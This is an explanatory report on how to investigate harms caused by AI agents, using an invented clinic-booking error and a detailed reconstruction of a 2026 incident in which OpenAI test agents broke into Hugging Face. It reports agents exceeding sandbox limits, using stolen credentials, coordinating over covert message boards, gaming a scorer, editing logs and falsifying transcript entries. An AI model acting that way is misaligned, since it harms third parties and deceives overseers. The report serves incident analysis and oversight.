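# Whose account counts when investigating harms caused by AI agents

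## What an investigation has to establish and who can speak to it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system, that takes many actions to complete a task with little human direction. When an agent causes harm, investigators can draw on four kinds of evidence, which can contradict one another: the records that computer systems keep automatically, whatever the agent wrote about its reasons, statements from the companies and people who built and ran it, and testimony from the people harmed. The problem became practical in 2026, when agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites those incidents as a reason to describe agents more systematically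 when something goes wrong. It notes that an ordinary AI failure may come down to one input and one output, while an agent's failure unfolds over many steps.

### How an agent works

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, so Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required four properties in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products. The system must work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, change things in the world instead of only conversing, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step guidance. A tool call is one action that an agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending a form. Agents pose a separate problem for investigators because their power to change things means they can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does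 harm when a person acts on its output.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. The model is one of four components. The others are the harness (the instructions and guardrails the model operates under), the tools, and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach.

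In an invented case, a physiotherapy clinic uses an agent to manage appointments. On Monday morning the manager types: "L. Marsh is off on Thursday. Cancel the appointments and let people know." The clinic employs both Leah Marsh and Leon Marsh, and Leon is the one taking the day off. The agent's run goes as follows.

1. The model writes out a line of reasoning: it needs Thursday's appointments for L. Marsh.
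2. It makes a tool call, a search of the booking system for that name and day.
3. The booking system returns twelve appointments, all of them Leah's, because its search shows only the first member of staff who matches.
4. The model writes that it has the list. It makes twelve tool calls to cancel the appointments and twelve more to text the patients, and each call comes back marked "success".
5. It tells the manager that it has cancelled twelve appointments and notified twelve patients.

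By noon the booking system has offered Leah's free slots to people on the waiting list, and they have taken nine of the twelve. On Thursday Leon's patients turn up and find nobody to treat them. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent reportedly removed another person from a gym's waiting list.

Three parties matter here. The developer is the organisation that built the model. The operator is the organisation or person running the agent when the harm occurred, here the clinic. An affected party is a person or organisation that bore the harm, whether or not it used the agent, so both Leah's patients and Leon's qualify. Developer and operator are sometimes the same company, but a business that wants an agent usually buys one, and nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini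 models. The EU's AI Act defines the roles differently. In its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "operator" covers the whole chain from provider to distributor, and the clinic would be a "deployer".

### Five questions about one bad Thursday

An inquiry at the clinic has to find out what happened, what caused it, why the agent acted as it did, what harm followed, and who is responsible.

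What happened is a matter of sequence. Which appointments disappeared, at what time, and under whose login?

The causes go further back and include every condition without which the cancellations would probably not have gone through: an ambiguous message, a search that showed one match, a harness that let the agent cancel without asking. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) arranges such conditions in a chain. System factors are training and design choices that stay the same across uses. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as an unclear task or a faulty tool. Both can cause what the paper calls cognitive errors, the flaws closest to the harm.

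Why the agent acted as it did is a narrower question than what caused the harm. The question is what led the model, given that message and that search result, to cancel twelve appointments when it could have asked which Marsh the manager meant. Ezell and colleagues suggest four places to look. The model may have failed to observe something (the full name "Leah" in the results), to understand it (that an initial can fit two people), to choose well (acting on a guess when a question would have taken a minute), or to carry out its choice properly. Only the last kind of failure seems to be ruled out here, since the agent did what it had set out to do. They use "cognitive" as a label for flaws visible in behaviour, without implying that the model has a human-like mind.

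An investigation also has to establish the harm separately. Two patients can lose identical appointments, and one may be barely affected while the other, six weeks out of knee surgery, loses a month of recovery. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that some existing classification schemes sort incidents by why they occurred and others by the damage they did. According to the paper, these schemes don't need to be merged because they address different questions.

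Responsibility depends on what each party ought to have done as well as on what happened. An important fact in judging it is how much freedom the agent had, and Pustozerova and colleagues advise recording both the freedom its designers intended and the freedom it had in the run that went wrong. Suppose the agent came with a confirmation step. A manager who pressed "approve" without reading the list of twelve names would bear a different responsibility from one who had switched the step off in March because it slowed down reception, even though the cancellations would look the same.

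### Four kinds of account

An account is any record or statement that someone offers as evidence of what happened or why. There are four kinds. A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as they occur. The log of one whole run, with its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a transcript. A self-explanation is what an agent says about its reasons, either in the reasoning it writes before acting (its chain of thought) or in reply to later questions. The other two kinds are accounts from the developer and operator, and accounts from the affected parties. The table shows what each kind could contribute at the clinic.

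| | Logs | The agent's self-explanation | Clinic and developer | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Twelve cancellations and twelve texts, with times | A summary of the run, which may leave steps out or add some | What the manager meant, and who was on leave | Whether a text arrived |
| What caused it | The search result that the model received | The ambiguity, if the model wrote about it | Why there was no confirmation step; how the developer trained the model | Perhaps an earlier mix-up of the same sort |
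| Why the agent acted as it did | Inputs and actions, but no reasons beyond the model's own words | A stated reason, accurate or not | The model's record on similar tasks | Nothing |
| What harm followed | Which slots went to other people | Nothing | Complaints and refunds | Pain, lost wages, wasted journeys |
| Who is responsible | Whose login and permissions the agent used | At most, whose instruction it was following | Contracts and policies, from parties with a stake in the answer | What the clinic had promised them |

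The chain of thought is hard to place in this scheme because it is part of the transcript. The transcript can show that the model wrote certain words before it acted, but not whether those words reflect what produced the action. Researchers call this correspondence faithfulness, and Ezell and colleagues warn that it is not always present.

The gaps in the table are easy to underrate. Every tool call in the clinic's log returned "success", so nothing in the log marks the run as a failure. An investigator needs the staff rota, or a conversation with the manager, to learn that anything went wrong. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example from web browsing, where the record of one session may not show whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier one.

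The developer may not see the whole run either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's public interface. Anthropic had no reliable way to group separate requests into sessions, and could not tell whether a person later reviewed the agent's work or whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were executed. If the clinic's agent reached its model by the same route, the developer might hold some scattered requests about someone called Marsh, but it would know nothing about the knee. A developer that also runs the product can see much more. Anthropic, for example, can follow its coding agent's work from start to finish.

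Affected parties fill part of the gap, and sometimes only they can. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when the effects of a failure are spread thinly over many people, developers and operators may have no way to detect it until somebody complains. They also cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. This shows how much automatic detection can miss in a setting built for monitoring, but it is weak evidence of how much an agent's victims know, because the figure includes all human reporters and covers cloud failures rather than harms by agents.

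### What the inquiry is for

How sure an investigator has to be depends on the purpose of the investigation, and nobody has settled that purpose for AI agents. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, say the precise goal of incident reporting is undefined and might be to reproduce an incident, support an audit or supply evidence for a court. In older fields, investigations have at least three distinct aims.

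One purpose of an investigation is to prevent a repeat. The National Transportation Safety Board (2021), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, works under a rule that directs it to find facts and probable causes and make safety recommendations, and not to determine rights, liabilities or blame. Its Australian counterpart, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), defines a contributing factor in its *Investigation report terminology* as, roughly, one without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious. "Probably" here means a likelihood of 66% or more.

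That is stricter than a civil court's test, but only for factors close to the accident. In the ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations*, Michael Walker and Kym Bills explain that the bureau requires each factor to have a probable connection only to the next factor in the chain, whereas an inquiry into responsibility generally asks how the factor relates to the accident itself. Suppose the clinic froze hiring, which left reception short-staffed, which led the manager to switch off the confirmation step, which let the cancellations through. If each of those three links is 70% likely, all three pass the ATSB's test, and the investigator reports the hiring freeze because another clinic might freeze hiring too. But if the freeze mattered only through this chain, and the links are independent, the chance that it made the difference on Thursday is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about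 34%, so a court would not find that it caused the harm.

The ATSB also reports "other factors that increased risk", a category that includes conditions it could not show, on the evidence, had contributed to the accident. These conditions can be worth fixing to prevent another accident, even though a court has no use for a cause that is only possible.

The second aim is to decide liability, for which the thresholds are familiar. *Standard of Proof*, a chapter in the report of the Al-Sweady Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the conduct of soldiers in Iraq, sets them out. A civil judge decides which version of a disputed fact is more likely than not to be correct, whereas a criminal jury must be sure. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that the missing confirmation step let the cancellations through, a civil judge can make that finding, but the ATSB's method would not list the step as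 a contributing factor and no jury should convict on it. The civil threshold stays the same for graver allegations, but a claim that the developer knew of the fault and hid it would need more cogent evidence than a claim that the manager was careless.

The third aim is to tell the public what happened. Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* bars public inquiries from ruling on civil or criminal liability. According to its explanatory notes, their purpose is to help restore public confidence by investigating the facts, and to recommend ways to prevent a recurrence. The Act sets no standard of proof, so an inquiry can publish conclusions it is unsure of if it labels them that way. The chairman of the Al-Sweady inquiry adopted a "flexible and variable" standard and used the wording of each finding to show which one he had applied: "I am sure" meant the criminal standard, "I accept" or "it is likely"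 meant the civil standard, and "I suspect" did not count as a finding.

Public registers of AI failures have an even lower threshold. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", so one patient's allegation could be enough to get the clinic listed. The AI Act's duty to report a "serious incident" has a higher threshold, starting at death, serious harm to health or property, or damage on a similar scale, so a cancelled physiotherapy session would probably not trigger it.

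### When the accounts conflict

Suppose that on Friday the manager asks the agent why it cancelled Leah's appointments. It replies that it had checked the staff rota first, but the transcript contains no call to the rota. The clinic tells a local newspaper that a software fault affected a small number of bookings. The company that sells the booking system responds that its search worked as designed. One patient insists that no text came, but the log records it as sent.

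Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that such incidents may have no single truth, only different "realities", because they occur where people and agents interact. That is persuasive about whether twelve lost appointments are "a small number", but much less so about whether the agent opened the rota, which is a matter of fact. The patient's account and the log may both be accurate, since sending a text and receiving one are different events. The dispute over the software fault is partly about how a search behaves and partly about who should have allowed for that behaviour. A single ranking of witnesses by credibility would have to treat all these disagreements as the same kind. The harder question is which account should prevail on each of the five questions when accounts conflict, and why.

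## One incident as each party told it: the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 AI agents broke into its internal systems. Three groups of investigators published accounts of the attack between 16 July and 26 August: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a small team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. The accounts differ on when the attack began, how many agents took part, what they were after and what they took. Most of the differences come from the evidence each group had when it wrote, but some come from OpenAI's choices about what to publish and when.

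### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face knew of the attack before anyone knew who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the break-in to "an autonomous AI agent system" that had moved through several of its internal clusters "over a weekend". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model powered the agents. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an open model that never had safeguards, and both guesses turned out to be wrong. It offered no motive. It reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, and it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

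OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own files. Its later technical report describes how the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI pointed to odd behaviour by agents inside its research systems. The security team found credentials for Hugging Face among files that agents had stored on an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials on 20 July and learned that it already had. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Until then, Hugging Face had not known who was behind the attack, and OpenAI had not known that its misbehaving agents had attacked Hugging Face.

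On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own, which made it both developer and operator. It had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI was confident that the models had broken in to get the answers because they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It did not say when the attack took place or how many agents were involved. Three days later Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing pressure on the company to explain itself. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was among those calling for more details.

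Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. According to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine they had used to launch the attack, a test server run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. It matched these against its own platform's logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It inferred that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the test solutions.

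In early August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, describing events that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents had first compromised Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for them, and had been using it as a message board. They overloaded it in early July. OpenAI cleared the board, patched the flaw and continued, but two days later the agents had built another board in a different way.

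Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report included a table of events going back to April. The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was by the METR and Redwood team, whom OpenAI had admitted to its offices. The team counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. They disagreed with the earlier accounts about the main motive.

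| Account | Record behind it | Number of agents | Dates | Motive | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Its own security logs | One "system" spread over many short-lived sandboxes | "Over a weekend" | None given | Some internal datasets, several credentials; customer data under review |
| OpenAI, 21 July | First findings of its internal investigation | None given; two models named | None given | Finding test solutions | Test solutions taken from a production database |
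| Hugging Face, 27 July, in Schneier | Platform logs, plus agents' logs from the launchpad | "The agent", with about 17,600 actions | 9 to 13 July | Stealing test solutions (inferred) | Five customer datasets, some search metadata, internal secrets |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Server records, agents' runs, training history | No total | First signs 20 April; Hugging Face compromised 11 to 13 July | Finding solutions online | Commands run on 41 production workers; four private code repositories downloaded |
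| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 1,300 transcripts; a copy of the message board | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 attacking | Mostly 7 to 13 July | Mainly learning how the test was scored | Outside their remit |

### When it began and when it ended

A reader who wants a single start date can choose from at least six, all in UTC and all defensible.

- **20 April:** agents write their first file to Artifactory.
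- **12 May:** an agent leaves a note there asking for a file it is missing, the first post on what becomes a message board.
- **26 June:** agents gain administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI set this as the first day that Wijk and colleagues could examine.
- **8 July:** with Artifactory rebuilt and the tests running again, agents get back onto the internet and start a new board.
- **9 July, 02:28:** the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.
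- **11 July, 04:38:** a Hugging Face machine returns internal data to the agents for the first time.

Hugging Face's own two accounts are compatible, although they seem to give different durations. The first disclosure used the vague phrase "over a weekend", while the reconstruction covers four and a half days. For the first two of those days, the agents were mostly preparing elsewhere. A version of the timeline that skybrian excerpted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* has them spending "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". That is about the time from the early hours of 11 July to the last recorded action on the 13th. Since 11 July was a Saturday, "over a weekend" was a fair description of the break-in.

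The incident's start date depends on what is being investigated. For the harm to Hugging Face, it is probably 11 July. An inquiry into causes has to go back at least to May, because OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack had learned to use improvised channels during training. On 26 May, about six weeks before the July attack, agents in a training run used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence of a link between the two events and treats them as separate, so the incident as OpenAI defines it began after agents had already gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face.

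Smaller differences in timing also come from what each party counted. OpenAI puts the first post on the new message board at 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00. They also say that, seven hours before its first message, the agent that started the board discovered it could create folders in Artifactory, so OpenAI's time is probably when the first folder was created.

The accounts of when the agents took over the launchpad are harder to reconcile. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, dates their first command there to 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates it to 08:30. Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, which favours the earlier time, but the gap remains unexplained.

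The accounts differ on how the attack ended. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that Hugging Face had "detected and stopped the activity", and Hugging Face did shut the agents out on the 13th. But Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents had already stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven they identified as the main coordinators. They suspect that an outside process killed these agents, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face's daily totals, as noze gives them, show the same decline: 7,677 actions on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th.

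### What better records changed

In July, both companies' accounts often read as though there had been one attacker. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers throughout to "the agent". This was reasonable given what Hugging Face could see, since many separate runs were sharing one launchpad and the same stolen credentials. Only OpenAI had the transcripts that could tell the runs apart.

Even with transcripts, the counts of agents and messages depend on what one includes. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also report that among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined. The copy of the board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of some 6,000 files, alongside roughly 63,000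 ordinary messages.

The independent team also corrected its account after receiving more data. It began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. OpenAI later supplied a broader set, selected by contact with the message board, which showed that PHASEONE was an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. The final set still had gaps and included some entries that agents had falsified.

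OpenAI's first statement named GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of an unreleased model, but Wijk and colleagues, using the transcripts, attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the unreleased model.

Hugging Face's second account described the damage more precisely than its first, narrowing the customer content accessed to five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. A month later, OpenAI reported more extensive damage, saying that agents had run commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. This doesn't contradict Hugging Face's count, because the repositories belonged to Hugging Face and were not customer content.

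According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in its code. But OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, and that the branch was later deleted without being merged. Hugging Face may have meant that no change survived. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach warns against reading such findings too broadly, since someone could have had the access to alter a package even if no unauthorised package shipped.

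Because its agents had taken the material, OpenAI could document some of the losses better than Hugging Face could. It knew less about what recovery involved. That information came from Hugging Face, which had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*.

### What OpenAI disclosed later

Some corrections needed no new forensic work. On 28 July OpenAI explained that its "pre-release model" was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release, which it presumably knew a week earlier. But the same update also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, which OpenAI had learned from its continuing review.

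Who noticed the attack, and when, took longer to settle. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. Reuters then reported that about a week passed before the agents were identified as the attackers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*.

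OpenAI's technical report later supported the outline of the Reuters story. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, the alert came on the 19th, and OpenAI made the connection on the 20th. The alert was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. So OpenAI had discovered something internally, but not the attack most readers of the July statement would have had in mind.

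The technical report also revealed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June responders traced a suspicious scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The statement of 21 July mentioned none of this and described the test environment as "highly isolated".

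Whoever wrote that statement may not have been hiding the warnings, since a company's first account may reflect only what has reached the people drafting it. OpenAI says the leaders handling the early July outage did not recognize the significance of the message board. But some of its staff had seen the relevant facts, which became public three months after they were first seen.

### Two readings of the motive

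By the end of July, Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the developer, agreed that the agents had been trying to steal test solutions. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hugging Face published its inference six days after OpenAI announced the same explanation, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Wijk and colleagues read the transcripts and reached a different conclusion. Each ExploitGym task hides a piece of data called a flag, which the agent must retrieve as proof that it has broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it rather than simply submit the flags. They hoped that records of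 other test runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the flags alone would have earned full marks.

The team examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In 97 cases the agent's reasoning showed interest in the scorer, and in 89 it showed interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, that motive was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. These figures are uncertain because an AI model did the sorting, the researchers had no time to check it closely, and an agent could want an earlier attempt for either reason. The figures are also based on what the agents wrote, which may not reflect their actual motives.

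OpenAI's report of the same day kept to the original explanation, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Its shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives both explanations. It calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", then says that most agents already had the correct flag and that reasoning about the grader often kept them working on Hugging Face. OpenAI had access to the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues used, so the difference is one of interpretation.

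Part of the explanation may be that "solution" can mean either the flag or a legitimate method of getting it. An agent with the flag might still have wanted the method. But this is unlikely to be the full explanation. According to OpenAI's own figures, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many of the agents had also concluded that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect that Hugging Face held a working method. The scorer is a better explanation of the main motive, though probably not of every agent's motive.

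Hugging Face could hardly have determined from its own logs whether the agents were looking for answers or for clues about the scorer, since either search would have led them to the same five datasets. The distinction matters for prevention, because restricting access to the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

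## What system logs show and where they fail

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked from different logs, and each log covered only part of what the agents did. The same thing happens in much smaller incidents, because one agent run passes through computers that belong to several organisations, and each keeps its own record.

### Four layers of record

| Layer | Who keeps it | What it contains | Could the agent alter it? |
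|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that runs the model, usually its developer | Everything sent to the model and everything it wrote back, including its reasoning | Probably not, since an agent's tools don't normally reach the developer's servers |
| Agent software | Whoever runs the harness: the firm that sells the agent, or the operator | The user's request, the standing instructions, each tool call and its result, output from safety filters | Yes, if the log is a file on a machine where the agent can run commands |
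| Tools | The companies behind them, such as the clinic's booking and text-message services | Requests received, the login behind each one, changes made, errors | Only if the agent's login carries the right to edit records |
| Affected site | The organisation whose systems the agent reached | Visits, logins, commands run on its machines, data read or changed | Yes, if the agent gains an administrator's powers there |

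At the clinic, the model's record shows a request to text a patient, and the text-message company's record shows whether the phone network accepted the message. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, because a fault can lie in the software around the model as easily as in the model.

A real case shows how misleading a single layer can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It recognised that the exercise was now impossible and issued an abort command, which failed because of a fault in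 Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also got into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information.

From the machine's logs alone, its owner would have seen an intruder gathering passwords. The transcript shows the attempts to stop, and the reason they failed is in the harness.

### What the layers need to hold

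Investigators also need records other than event logs. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the exact version of the model and a history of changes to it. They also ask for settings such as the random seed, without which nobody can rerun the incident under the same conditions, and for the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. At the clinic, that would include a copy of Thursday's diary from before the cancellations. Without it, reception could learn that the agent had cancelled twelve appointments and still struggle to restore the diary.

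Pustozerova and colleagues, whose list covers attacks on agents, add several items that matter just as much without an attack. One is the agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one run to the next. Suppose the clinic's agent had saved a note in March that "L. Marsh" meant Leah. Thursday's transcript would show the agent correctly following a wrong note, and the mistake itself would be in a run from months earlier. They advise recording what the agent reads from and writes to memory. If the agent can change its memory, the operator should keep a full copy, not just a version number.

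Another item is the chain of delegation, meaning who asked for the task, which agents passed it on, and whose identity each tool call used. If the clinic's agent works through the manager's login, the booking company's log will show that the manager cancelled twelve appointments, with no sign that an agent was involved.

Even an accurate log entry can be hard to use. An agent that operates a website by clicking may log only screen positions, but an investigator needs to know that a click landed on "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap, a computer security term for the difference between low-level events and their meaning. They also warn that the clocks on different systems may be out of sync. A difference of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of two events and make an effect look like a cause.

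Logs may also be deleted before anyone investigates. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026 and came to light in August. Anthropic still had the transcript because the incident occurred in an internal test, but a customer's transcript of the same age would normally have been deleted unless the operator had kept its own copy, as some laws require. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs longer for riskier work, such as handling people's money, even before anything has gone wrong.

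### How to tell whether someone has changed a log

The Hugging Face attack gave investigators good reason to ask which records the agents could edit. According to Wijk and colleagues, the METR and Redwood team, agents commonly edited log files they could reach on their own machines. This did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a separate mechanism. The team also saw agents try to change or delete messages on the message board, but never saw one succeed. However, agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The team thinks a significant alteration is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

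A standard defence is a hash chain, which makes later changes visible. It relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any piece of text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text that matches it. In a hash chain, the fingerprint for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

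hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀.

A toy version, small enough to check by hand, starts from 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose somebody at the clinic later changes the second entry from 12 cancellations to 11.

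| Entry | Fingerprint in the original log | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Found 12 appointments | 0 × 31 + 12 = 12, remainder **12** | **12** |
| 2. Cancelled 12 (changed to 11) | 12 × 31 + 12 = 384, remainder **93** | 12 × 31 + 11 = 383, remainder **92** |
| 3. Texted 12 patients | 93 × 31 + 12 = 2,895, remainder **82** | 92 × 31 + 12 = 2,864, remainder **51** |

Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 51 at the end instead of the original 82. A real system works the same way but uses a function such as SHA-256, which has so many possible fingerprints that finding a match by trial and error is hopeless.

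A person or agent with full control of the log could still change entry 2 and then replace every later fingerprint. The chain protects the log from this only if the clinic regularly deposits the latest fingerprint somewhere that the agent and the staff can't reach, such as with its insurer. An insurer holding the number 82 would know that a log ending in 51 was not the original. It could also tell if someone had deleted the last entry, which the chain alone wouldn't reveal because the first two entries would still form a valid chain.

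A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the booking system wrongly logs an appointment as cancelled, the chain preserves the error. Unaltered records can still be false, as they were with Horizon, the faulty accounting software whose records British courts relied on to convict sub-postmasters. Pustozerova and colleagues call for records that resist or reveal tampering, but also point out that an attacker who knows how the reporting works can design an attack that does not show up in the report. The best check on a false entry is probably a second record that the agent could not have changed. For example, a command that an agent says it ran on somebody else's server should have left a trace on that server.

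### The defects in the Hugging Face transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. The transcripts still had three kinds of defect.

The first was time. Each transcript gave an approximate start and end but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing power available. The team estimated the times by finding points where a transcript happened to contain the real time, such as a fresh reply from a web server, and spacing the actions between them evenly. To test the method, it hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was around 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

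That test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and predictions are easiest where many times are known. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to chart activity by the hour, but much less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first. In one case the analysis placed an act of tampering before the message board existed, and the team now suspects a scrambled transcript, a wrong time or a false alarm.

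Most transcripts were also missing small pieces. Some broke off early. In others, the agent's software environment had reset, which erased the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages under its own name and reasoned about having no memory of sending them.

To estimate how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one. The team estimated that its transcripts captured slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's first selection of about 285 transcripts captured only about 30%.

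Other investigators could copy this method because it uses one record to measure the gaps in another. It requires that second record, and it can't detect activity that appears in neither. The agents also communicated outside the main board, though the team believes this was a small share of the total.

The last defect was deliberate. Agents had falsified one or more entries in about 7% of the transcripts, at least 96 of them. Every case the team found was a small and obvious test, in which the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer and did not mention people. The team argues that if agents had managed to falsify their records on a large scale, it would expect to have seen some medium-sized attempts too, and it saw none. That inference is reasonable but weak for this kind of evidence, because better falsifications are harder to find. The team's own scan missed some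 that it later came across.

### When there is too much to read

Many of those transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Nobody could read 1,300 of them during the team's six days at OpenAI, so AI agents did most of the reading. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The AI analysts made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while, and Wijk and colleagues expect others remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

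More troublingly, the AI analysts often took on the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one episode, an agent with stolen credentials proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the team had a second analyst review the same behaviour, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from the board, which consisted of the other agents taking part in the attack.

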